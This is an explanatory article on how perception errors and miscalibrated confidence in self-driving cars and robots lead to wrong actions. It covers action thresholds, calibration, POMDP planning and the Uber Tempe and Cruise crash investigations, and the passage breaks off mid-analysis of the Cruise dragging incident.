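# Perception errors in self-driving cars and robots as a test of how confidently AI acts on false beliefs

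## How a machine's picture of its surroundings becomes an action

Self-driving cars and mobile robots steer using a description of their surroundings, which software computes many times a second from cameras and other sensors. The description lists nearby objects and their types, positions and likely movements. Engineers call a mistake in this description a perception error. Such errors can make a vehicle brake for nothing or keep driving towards something real. Because the vehicle stores much of what its software computed, there is a more exact record of these errors than of most AI mistakes.

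Tesla drivers have often reported that their cars brake for nothing. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing summary of an investigation by the US road-safety regulator, describes the typical complaint, in which a car on adaptive cruise control at highway speed loses 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and the driver, who sees no vehicle ahead, presses the accelerator to override it. Many of these drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The opposite error killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car controlled by Uber's developmental driving system hit her at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's radar had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National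 Transportation Safety Board, the US government's accident investigator, which obtained the car's recordings.

Recordings from the Uber car show that its software classified the woman as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. We don't know what the Teslas' software took to be true. If it mistook shadows for obstacles, that would explain many of the complaints, but the regulator's summary contains drivers' accounts and no record of what the software represented when the cars slowed.

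### From sensor reading to steering command

The classical design, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), is a chain of separate modules that begins with the sensors. Uber's car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A localization module works out where the car is by matching the sensor readings to a detailed map. A detector draws a box around each object and assigns it a class, such as "vehicle", and a score. A tracker links the boxes from successive moments into one object with a history and a speed, and a prediction module extends that movement several seconds into the future. The planner turns these beliefs about the surroundings into a path or an action by computing a route through the predicted scene. A controller converts the route into steering, throttle and braking. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues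 (2025) found much the same architecture in ground robots and drones. Those machines mostly avoid nearby obstacles, while cars also track other road users and predict their movements.

Each handover in this chain loses information. Suppose a detector gives an object a 60% chance of being a vehicle, 30% of being a cyclist and 10% of being a pedestrian. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual interface, which passes on only the likeliest class and the best estimate of position and speed. The prediction module receives "vehicle", exactly as it would for a detection at 99%, and forecasts a vehicle's movement. The lost 40% matters in practice because the likeliest class can change. In driving data released by Lyft, it changed for 2.1% of all tracked road users while the car was observing them. Few of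 these changes were brief flickers. When Ivanovic and colleagues took a majority vote over half a second, it corrected only 1 to 3% of them.

Some information is lost even earlier, because detectors produce many weak candidates and the software discards those that score below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.30, later stages receive nothing about a pedestrian who scores 0.29. The remaining detections can also lose detail. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that modules often exchange only selected descriptors such as position, velocity, acceleration and distance, which would leave out a turned head or a foot already off the kerb.

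The Tempe recordings show a more serious loss of information, between tracking and prediction. Whenever Uber's software changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's earlier positions to predict its path. From 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and at each switch the software predicted that the object would stay still. A woman walking steadily across the road therefore reached the prediction module as a series of new, motionless objects. The switching was evidence that the software could not identify her, but no later stage could use that evidence.

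Later stages can also correct an error or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues traced what happens when an attacker feeds false readings to a lidar. Combining several sensors may suppress the fake object. But if it appears in enough frames, the tracker can treat intermittent detections as a continuous object. The prediction module can then predict an imminent collision with a fake object at medium range, and the planner brakes hard. A fake object that arises by accident could presumably affect these stages in the same way.

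Designers have tried to reduce the information lost between modules. The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* lists systems that pass on probabilities, systems that pass on the network's internal features instead of labels, and systems that remove or bypass a module such as the tracker.

Designers of end-to-end networks go further and train the whole chain together. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term "end-to-end" covers very different systems. In the narrowest sense, it means a network that maps camera images straight to steering. Many current systems still detect, track and predict inside the network, but their designers train these parts together to improve the final plan.

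Joint training counteracts compounded errors and lost information, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), but it does not by itself pass uncertainty on to later stages. *UncAD* (2025) observes that end-to-end systems typically build a deterministic internal map, which represents only one version of the road. End-to-end training also makes errors harder to study, because a network that turns pixels directly into steering does not produce the intermediate descriptions that a modular car can log, such as "bicycle, static, not on path".

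### Kinds of false belief

A machine's belief here means the state of the world that its software represents and acts on. Calling it a belief doesn't imply that the machine has a mind. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the output of perception as W + ε, where W is the actual world and ε is the error. They add that work on driving policies usually assumes ideal perception, which means setting ε to zero.

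The error takes several forms. A phantom object, or false positive, is one that the system represents but that isn't there. A missed object, or false negative, is a real one that the system either doesn't represent or represents as harmless. In a misclassification, the system registers a real object but gets its kind wrong. A system can also be wrong about its own position. A car that places itself a metre too far left on its map will misjudge which objects are in its lane, even if it has detected all of them. Uber's system guarded against this by continually comparing lidar and other readings with its stored map.

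These forms overlap. The woman in Tempe was a missed object for most of the 5.6 seconds because the software represented her as harmless, partly as a result of misclassifying her. But a wrong label does not always cause harm. For example, a car may mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist and still stop in time.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability, stated or implied, that a system gives to a belief or to its own success. Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the system is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it concretely: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each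 bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections, from a detector whose cut-off is 0.4.

| Confidence bin | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
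| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.785 | 0.74 | | ECE = 0.085 |

Overall the detector looks only 4.5 points too confident. The ECE is almost twice that because underconfidence in the lowest bin does not cancel overconfidence in the others in the formula. The top bin matters most for driving, and 15% of the detections in it are wrong despite near-certain confidence.

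Neural networks are often overconfident, meaning their confidence is higher than the rate at which they are right. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older network with a much deeper one on the same image-recognition task. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute this gap to training, which can still improve a large network's score by raising its confidence once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.

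Bad conditions widen the gap. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) adapted the measure to object detectors, counting a detection as correct when its centre was close enough to a real object's centre. They tested a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on ordinary street scenes, then on the same scenes with ten kinds of artificial corruption.

| Calibration error | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
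|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Standard correction, fitted per class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |

The correction adjusts scores after training, using held-out ordinary scenes. It removed at least as many percentage points of error on corrupted scenes as on ordinary ones, but the remaining error was more than twice as large on corrupted scenes for the camera and almost four times as large for the lidar. A variant that also accounts for how unfamiliar each object is to the network reduced the error on corrupted scenes only slightly more, to 7.2% for the camera and 6.9% for the lidar.

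A low calibration error is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The detection formula averages over only the objects that a detector reported, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed. This is a serious gap because, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments, changed conditions hurt detectors mainly by making them miss objects. The paper also concludes that recalibration can repair confidence while accuracy still falls. A system can even be perfectly calibrated by attaching its long-run success rate to every prediction, but its confidence then gives no hint about which predictions to distrust.

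### Three faults

The Tempe crash also shows that a roughly correct belief does not guarantee a sensible action. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software placed a bicycle fully in the car's path, which was close enough to the truth to call for braking. But Uber had designed the system to suppress braking for one second at that point, because the company was concerned that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. By then the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the system only began to slow the car gradually.

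An analysis of any such failure has to keep three faults apart:

- **False belief:** the system represents the world wrongly.
- **Unfounded confidence:** the probability it attaches to a belief does not fit the evidence it has.
- **Planner fault:** the confidence is sound, but the planner ignores it or responds badly.

False beliefs and flawed planning rules need different repairs. Better sensors or training may correct a false belief, but they would not have removed Uber's one-second delay. Both problems can contribute to the same crash, and the published Tempe timeline documents false beliefs as well as a planning rule that delayed braking. The timeline lists labels and predicted paths without probabilities, so it does not show how far the software's confidence was at fault. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an alleged case of unfounded confidence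 involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. The suspected defect was a failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded the system and to warn the driver.

A planner can sometimes ignore uncertainty without making a mistake. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes valuing uncertainty by how much resolving it would improve the plan. The method samples plausible versions of the scene and estimates how much better the plan would be if the planner were given the real one. If a car would take the same path past a litter bin as past a postbox, its planner doesn't need to distinguish between them. When the distinction would change the plan, the planner needs an action threshold, which is the probability of a hazard above which the benefit of an action, such as braking, outweighs its drawbacks.

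### Who is there to correct the error

The consequences of all three faults depend on whether a human is supervising. In driver assistance, a person watches the road and must step in, as the Tesla drivers did with the accelerator. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that job, so the system needs its own fallback action, such as pulling over. Uber's test car was designed to rely on its operator in emergencies, and she was looking away. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026) reported in August that driverless cars for hire were operating, but only in some cities. Waymo planned to remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*), and by October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi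 coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo also calls the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", which *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) interprets as aimed at Tesla. Waymo has an obvious commercial interest in making that claim. A supervising driver can stop a false belief from causing a crash, so a clean crash record under supervision is poor evidence about the software alone.

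Language agents work in a similar loop. A language agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a command that edits files. After each call, it reads the result and chooses its next step based on the instruction and everything that has happened so far. Its beliefs about its files or its progress depend on how the model reads that history, and an action based on something made up or misread is called a hallucinated action. Confidence in single steps is a poor guide to whether the whole run will succeed. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) imagine two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 per step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the run. But the run's actual chance of success is 0.5 if both steps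 need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

Cars and robots make a good testbed for studying how AI acts on false beliefs because investigators can check the software's beliefs against outside facts. In Tempe, for example, a woman was on the road, however the software classified her. Recordings show what the software believed and did to a tenth of a second, and results such as speed, distance and injury can be measured. But if the software never represented an object, the record of its beliefs won't show that anything was missing, so investigators need a second source, such as raw video or a human annotator, to discover the omission. They also need access to the data. The Tempe timeline exists because Uber gave investigators its data and a playback of what the sensors had registered.

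## When an uncertain machine should act

Braking can still be the right decision when a car has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. Drivers slow down for a ball that rolls into the road, although usually no child follows it. To judge whether a machine acted too confidently, we need to know how likely the hazard was, given the available evidence, and how bad a false alarm or a missed hazard would have been.

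### The action threshold

Suppose a car's software gives a probability p that a real object is in its path, and the planner can either brake or carry on. Let F be the cost of braking for nothing, which includes the jolt, the lost time and the risk from traffic behind. Let M be the extra loss from not braking for something real, meaning the expected damage if the car carries on minus the expected damage if it brakes. Braking wastes F with probability 1 − p, and carrying on loses M with probability p. The planner should therefore brake when

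$$pM>(1-p)F,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. With F = 1 and M = 1,000, it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the car should brake even for an object that has only a 0.5% chance of existing. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M. If braking for nothing did no harm, the threshold would be zero and the car would never move.

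Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for any decision between two options. Elkan points out that it can be best to act as if one thing is true even when another is more probable, as when a bank declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The same reasoning applies to treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors usually weigh the harms and benefits by intuition, but how probable a disease must be before they treat it still varies with the stakes. They may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

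M is easy to get wrong. Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. A car's designers would break that rule if they set M to the whole cost of a crash when braking could have prevented only part of it. If an object is so close that braking would only soften the impact, M is the difference in cost between the full impact and the softer one.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes another mistake, which is to count the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. Suppose an object is 10% likely to be a real pedestrian, and half of all pedestrians in that position would step clear in time. A planner can multiply the 10% by half the crash loss, or multiply a 5% chance of a collision by the full loss. If it multiplies 5% by half the loss, it counts the pedestrians who step clear twice and underestimates the danger.

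### Rare hazards and frequent false alarms

Most moments of driving contain no obstacle that calls for braking. Say that one moment in 10,000 does, and that a detector raises an alarm for 99% of real obstacles and for 0.1% of empty moments. A million moments then look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Nothing there | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

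Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms (9%) are real, but that is 90 times the action threshold, so the car should brake at every alarm. The needless braking then adds a loss of 1,000, and the one obstacle that the detector misses adds another 1,000. If the car never braked, the loss would be 100,000. The false alarms would outweigh the benefit of braking only if real obstacles appeared in fewer than about one in a million moments.

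A good policy can produce mostly false alarms, so reacting to a phantom obstacle does not by itself prove overconfidence. Suppose that only 9% of the obstacles a car brakes for are real, but that braking is still the right decision at those odds. Software that puts the probability at 9% each time is perfectly calibrated, while software that puts it at 90% is badly overconfident, even though both are right to brake. Similarly, a car that correctly gives objects a 0.05% chance of being real and drives on will hit something about once in 2,000 such cases without having decided badly.

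If each moment lasts a second, the car in the example brakes for nothing about every 17 minutes, which few passengers would accept. Their objection might mean that F is larger than the designers assumed. It might also mean that the car needs a better detector, because following the threshold only gives the best action for the available evidence, however poor.

A detector's probabilities will also be wrong if the base rate differs between training and use. If half of its training examples contain an obstacle, the same alarm is right 99.9% of the time in training and 9% of the time on the road. Elkan proved how to correct for this, provided that obstacles and empty scenes each look the same in both settings. The correction multiplies the detector's odds by the prior odds on the road and divides by the prior odds in training. A weaker signal that scores 90% in the balanced training set falls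 to 0.09% on the road, just below the action threshold. Without the correction, the car would brake when it should carry on.

### When the confidence is wrong

Miscalibration does harm when it puts the decision on the wrong side of the threshold, and otherwise it costs nothing. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out the expected loss. In the terms used here, if objects with a given score are real with frequency c, and the action threshold is t, a decision on the wrong side loses

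$$(F+M)\,|c-t|.$$

Suppose a car assigns a 99% probability to objects that are real 60% of the time. It is off by 39 percentage points, but it loses nothing by the error because it should brake at either probability. If it assigns 0.05% to objects that are real 0.5% of the time, it is off by less than half a percentage point, but it drives on when it should brake. Each time, the expected loss is equal to about four needless brakings.

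Average calibration scores are a poor guide to such errors. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors from the fast YOLO family had an expected calibration error of 0.03 or less in every weather condition tested. Even an error that small can be 30 times an action threshold of 0.1%. Checking calibration directly near that threshold takes a lot of data, because 1,000 candidates with a true probability of 0.1% would contain one real object on average.

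In many systems, the detector's cut-off removes such candidates anyway. If the scores are calibrated and the cut-off is 0.30, the planner behaves as if hitting the object were only 2.3 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, at least until a later frame raises the score.

If the scores aren't true probabilities, the cut-off can differ from the action threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that moving the cut-off leads to the same decisions as recalibrating the scores, as long as a higher score means an object is more likely to be there. Designers can also search a set of test cases for the cut-off whose errors do the least total harm, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. Either way, the result holds only for conditions like those in the data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* criticises two earlier studies for setting their cut-offs once, on data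 resembling the training data, which doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate when the weather changes.

*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes lowering the detector's cut-off score when image quality is poor, so that it misses fewer pedestrians. This is right if fog lowers the scores of real pedestrians, so that a score of 0.2 in fog is as strong evidence of a pedestrian as 0.4 in sunshine. If fog raises scores instead, a lower cut-off mostly adds false alarms.

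A calibrated system can still act badly, because its probabilities only have to be right on average across the cases that get the same score. Suppose the software gives every dim shape at the roadside a 0.08% probability of being a person about to cross, and 0.08% of them are. That is below the threshold for braking, so the car never brakes for them. But if all of these people are among the tenth of shapes that are moving, the probability for a moving shape is 0.8%, well above the threshold, and the car should brake. Changing the threshold can't separate the moving shapes from the rest, because they all have the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this error grouping loss, and reducing it takes a model that tells the two groups apart.

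The rule also cannot be applied where the detector reports nothing. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) notes that ordinary detectors attach a confidence to each object they report but give no probability that the remaining space is empty. The paper's model instead learns a density of objects over the image. If Λ is the expected number of objects in a region, the model gives the region a probability of e^(−Λ) of being empty. With an action threshold of 0.1%, the car would brake once Λ in its path exceeded about 0.001. These probabilities were well calibrated in tests on street, indoor and drone images, although the paper does not claim that the model detects objects more accurately than existing systems.

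### Waiting for more evidence

A planner can often wait a few tenths of a second for more sensor data before choosing. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, described a similar choice in medicine using two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does not treat the patient if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and otherwise orders a test and acts on the result.

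A second look helps only if it could change the decision, and even then the gain can be small. Of the 1,099 alarms from before, 1,000 are false, so braking at once for every alarm wastes 1,000. If the car instead waits for a second, independent look of the same quality and brakes only if the alarm repeats, it avoids nearly all of the false braking but misses 1% of the 99 real obstacles, for a loss of about 990. Even if the delay did no harm, waiting would reduce the total loss by only 9. If the second look caught 99.99% of real obstacles, waiting would reduce the loss by about 990, and it would be better than braking at once as long as the delay added less than 1% of M to the loss from each real obstacle.

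Successive camera frames are rarely independent, so ten frames that agree may be little better evidence than one. Yan and colleagues model missed detection as a state that a perception system enters and leaves at random, so a miss tends to last for some time. A detector that misses a dark coat in one frame will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later, and one that mistakes a shadow for a solid object will probably repeat that error too.

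A car keeps moving while its planner waits. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it covers 2 metres every tenth of a second. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) calculates an emergency braking distance to decide which pedestrians matter most in testing. It assumes 0.4 seconds of processing time and a friction coefficient of 0.3, which is low, as on a slippery road. Under those assumptions, a car at 20 m/s travels 8 metres during processing and another 68 while braking. If an object appears 96 metres ahead, the planner can wait one second and still stop the car in time. If it waits half a second longer, the car is 10 metres short of the distance it needs and hits the object at about 28 km/h. Uber's system also waited, by suppressing braking for one second, in which a car travels about 17 metres at the speed of the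 Tempe crash.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* turns this trade-off into a rule for cars that can consult a larger model over a network. The car sends a query if the expected improvement in its plan outweighs the drawbacks of the query and the delay, provided the answer is expected before the car reaches the first obstacle that may require a decision. Otherwise it follows its own cautious plan. On a simulated route of about 110 metres at a target speed of 6 m/s, a car using this rule sent two queries and finished in 22.4 seconds. A car that sent queries at fixed intervals sent four and took 24.1 seconds, and one that sent none took 25.9 seconds. For emergency braking, the answer would have to arrive earlier, by the last point from which the car can still stop.

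### Slowing down, and planning over many possible worlds

Real planners have more choices than braking fully or not at all. In an invented example, slowing down does a tenth as much harm as a needless stop and prevents 80% of the harm if the object is real.

| Action | Cost if nothing is there | Cost if the object is real | Best if the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 | below 0.0125% |
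| Slow down | 0.1 | 200 | 0.0125% to 0.45% |
| Stop | 1 | 0 | above 0.45% |

If the car can also slow down without stopping, it should react to much weaker signals than before but stop only for stronger ones. Phantom reactions become more frequent but gentler. Slowing down also makes waiting less risky, because at 15 m/s the braking distance on the same slippery road is 38 metres instead of 68.

To plan a whole sequence of such actions, engineers use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities with which each action changes the state, the probabilities of each observation in each state, and a cost for every combination of state and action. The planner never knows the true state. It keeps a probability distribution b over all of them, and after taking action a and observing o it updates the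 distribution by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum predicts where the world has moved, and the factor O raises the probability of states that fit the new observation. The planner then picks the action with the lowest total of immediate and future expected costs:

$$V(b)=\min_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a)+\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b'_{a,o})\Big]$$

The second term includes the value of information, so the planner needs no separate rule for when to wait. When a car approaches a parked van that may hide a child, slowing down and moving towards the centre of the road reduces the damage from a possible collision and gives the car a better view behind the van. A planner that assumes the most likely state, in which there is no child, has no reason to do either.

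These equations can rarely be solved exactly in traffic. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel count the possible futures of a crowd in which each person can move in eight directions at every step. Five people over ten steps give 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. Practical planners sample a few of these futures or simplify the problem in other ways.

### Disputed costs, traffic behind and the freezing robot

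One objection is that nobody knows F and M. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes that such harms are often hard to quantify even in medicine, as when a woman with a risky gene considers having both breasts removed as a precaution. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weigh the harms of treatment by their own values, and the threshold rises in proportion to that weight. But a patient usually bears both kinds of harm, whereas on the road the passenger feels the needless braking and the pedestrian bears most of the harm from a miss. If a company doubles F to please its passengers, it roughly doubles the threshold and passes the added risk to people who had no say.

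The theory doesn't determine whose costs should count, but people who disagree about that can still agree on many decisions. Anyone who thinks hitting an obstacle is at least eleven times as bad as braking for nothing should want the car to brake when there is a 9% chance that the obstacle is real. The exact ratio matters at lower probabilities. Designers can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a ratio, since any cut-off for braking implies one.

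Needless braking can also cause a rear-end crash, so F depends on the traffic. Suppose F is 1 on an empty road. If another car is following so closely that hard braking has a 2% chance of causing a crash with a loss of 300, F rises to 7 and the threshold rises to about 0.7%, still far below 9%. This increase is a reason to track the traffic behind and to brake gently where possible.

Excessive caution can stop a robot from moving at all. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot in a dense crowd stops or makes pointless detours because its planner judges every path ahead unsafe, although a workable path usually exists. One explanation is that the further ahead the planner predicts, the more places each pedestrian might be, and avoiding all of them leaves no path open. Safety margins with guaranteed coverage, such as those from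 conformal prediction, could have the same effect if they are wide.

Trautman and Krause argue that a robot freezes in a crowd because its planner ignores how people make room for each other and for a robot, and that uncertainty has little to do with it. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk, an optimal planner would still freeze when the gaps between people were too narrow, because every path would lead to a predicted collision. Such a planner overestimates the probability that moving will end in a collision. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) accepts this argument but still counts rapidly growing uncertainty as one of the causes. The two views are compatible, since accurate predictions can open paths that overly wide predictions block, but are not enough to get a robot through a packed crowd.

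Assuming that people will always give way would be dangerous, because the robot would then plan as if it controlled the crowd. Trautman and Krause instead treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict how everyone, including the robot, will adjust to everyone else. Trautman and Patel reproduce results from trials of this approach with a real robot. A run counted as unsafe if the robot could not get through without a collision. Without a model of cooperation, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe, compared with 19% of 108 runs with one. Caution without such a model therefore did not make the robot safe. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* also reports that unsafe runs were more than three times as common without the model, and that a simpler planner, which only reacts to nearby obstacles, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder,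 all the planners consistently failed.

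## Crash investigations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline of the Tempe crash detailed enough to estimate when the car could still have stopped. Investigators have since examined crashes involving other systems, some with less complete recordings.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The radar first detected the woman 350 feet (107 metres) ahead of the car. She had walked about 10 feet from the median on the car's left and was still walking right, towards the car's lane. The table shows what the software believed about her from then on.

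| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her to be | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere after each change |
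| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. It usually assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane, so whenever it kept either label on the woman for a moment, it expected her to travel alongside the car. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, although the software could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. This was a serious gap. Uber's test operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside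 crosswalks.

The changing labels were a sign of doubt, but a planner that accounted for it might not have braked any earlier. Suppose it had given equal weight to a vehicle in the next lane, a bicycle in the next lane and a stationary object. None of these would have entered the car's path, so the estimated risk would still have been close to zero. The software also needed to consider that the object might be crossing the road.

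The planner plotted a path to the right of the object 1.5 seconds before impact. That path made sense for a stationary object, but the woman was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible.

Uber's emergency rules then applied. They covered situations in which preventing a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, and it didn't warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if braking within the same limits could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The threshold for action should reflect all the harm that braking would prevent, including the harm avoided by making a crash less severe.

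A simplified calculation gives an idea of what this cost. At 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, a car covers 23.2 metres in 1.2 seconds. If Uber's car had braked at 7 m/s² over that distance, it would have hit the woman at

$$v=\sqrt{19.3^2-2\times 7\times 23.2}\approx 7\ \text{m/s},$$

which is about 16 mph instead of 39. The impact would have had about a sixth of the energy. The calculation ignores the time that brakes take to build up and Uber's limit on how fast braking could increase. It also ignores the fact that the car was already slowing for a planned turn, which put it about a metre closer to her and would add one or two miles per hour.

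The limit on how quickly braking builds up strongly affects the impact speed. At 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking and, with the other assumptions unchanged, hits the woman at 34 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have reduced the impact speed by only about 5 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the car hits her at 22 mph.

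By the same kind of estimate, the car would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop completely within its original braking limits. At that moment, the software expected a bicycle to continue along the next lane. Because of this false prediction, the car did not start braking when it could still have avoided the crash within those limits. The emergency rules then kept it from using the remaining time well.

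Volvo and Uber each simulated what other software would have done. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17, mostly by giving her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The calculation above leaves out the effect of that extra time. Uber found that its software from September 2018 would have recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. Both results need some caution because each company was testing its own product on a crash whose details it already knew, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

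After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show whether its original concern about false alarms was justified at 45 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for relying on one person to watch the road without checking that she did.

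### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, the human driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024), a filing with California's utilities regulator, includes an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm the company had hired.

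Until the Nissan hit the woman, the self-driving car had perceived both correctly. It classified her as a pedestrian, tracked her and predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But its planner checked only whether either of them would enter the car's own path, not whether they might hit each other, so it did not predict that one of them would end up in its lane. Over the next two and a half seconds, the car sped up slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph.

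The first impact is weak evidence of bad perception. Exponent calculated that, to avoid the woman, the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. The car's tracking of her had become intermittent as she tumbled, and it started braking only 0.25 seconds before impact. Earlier braking might have reduced her injuries, but Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car "braked aggressively", which overstates the braking before contact, when the car slowed by only about half a mile per hour.

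The dragging resulted from false beliefs about the collision. The software worked out where an object had hit the car from the object's tracked position just before the impact. The relevant lidars then detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the track placed her beside the car and the software registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software's response to a side impact was less severe: to move to the outermost lane and stop there.

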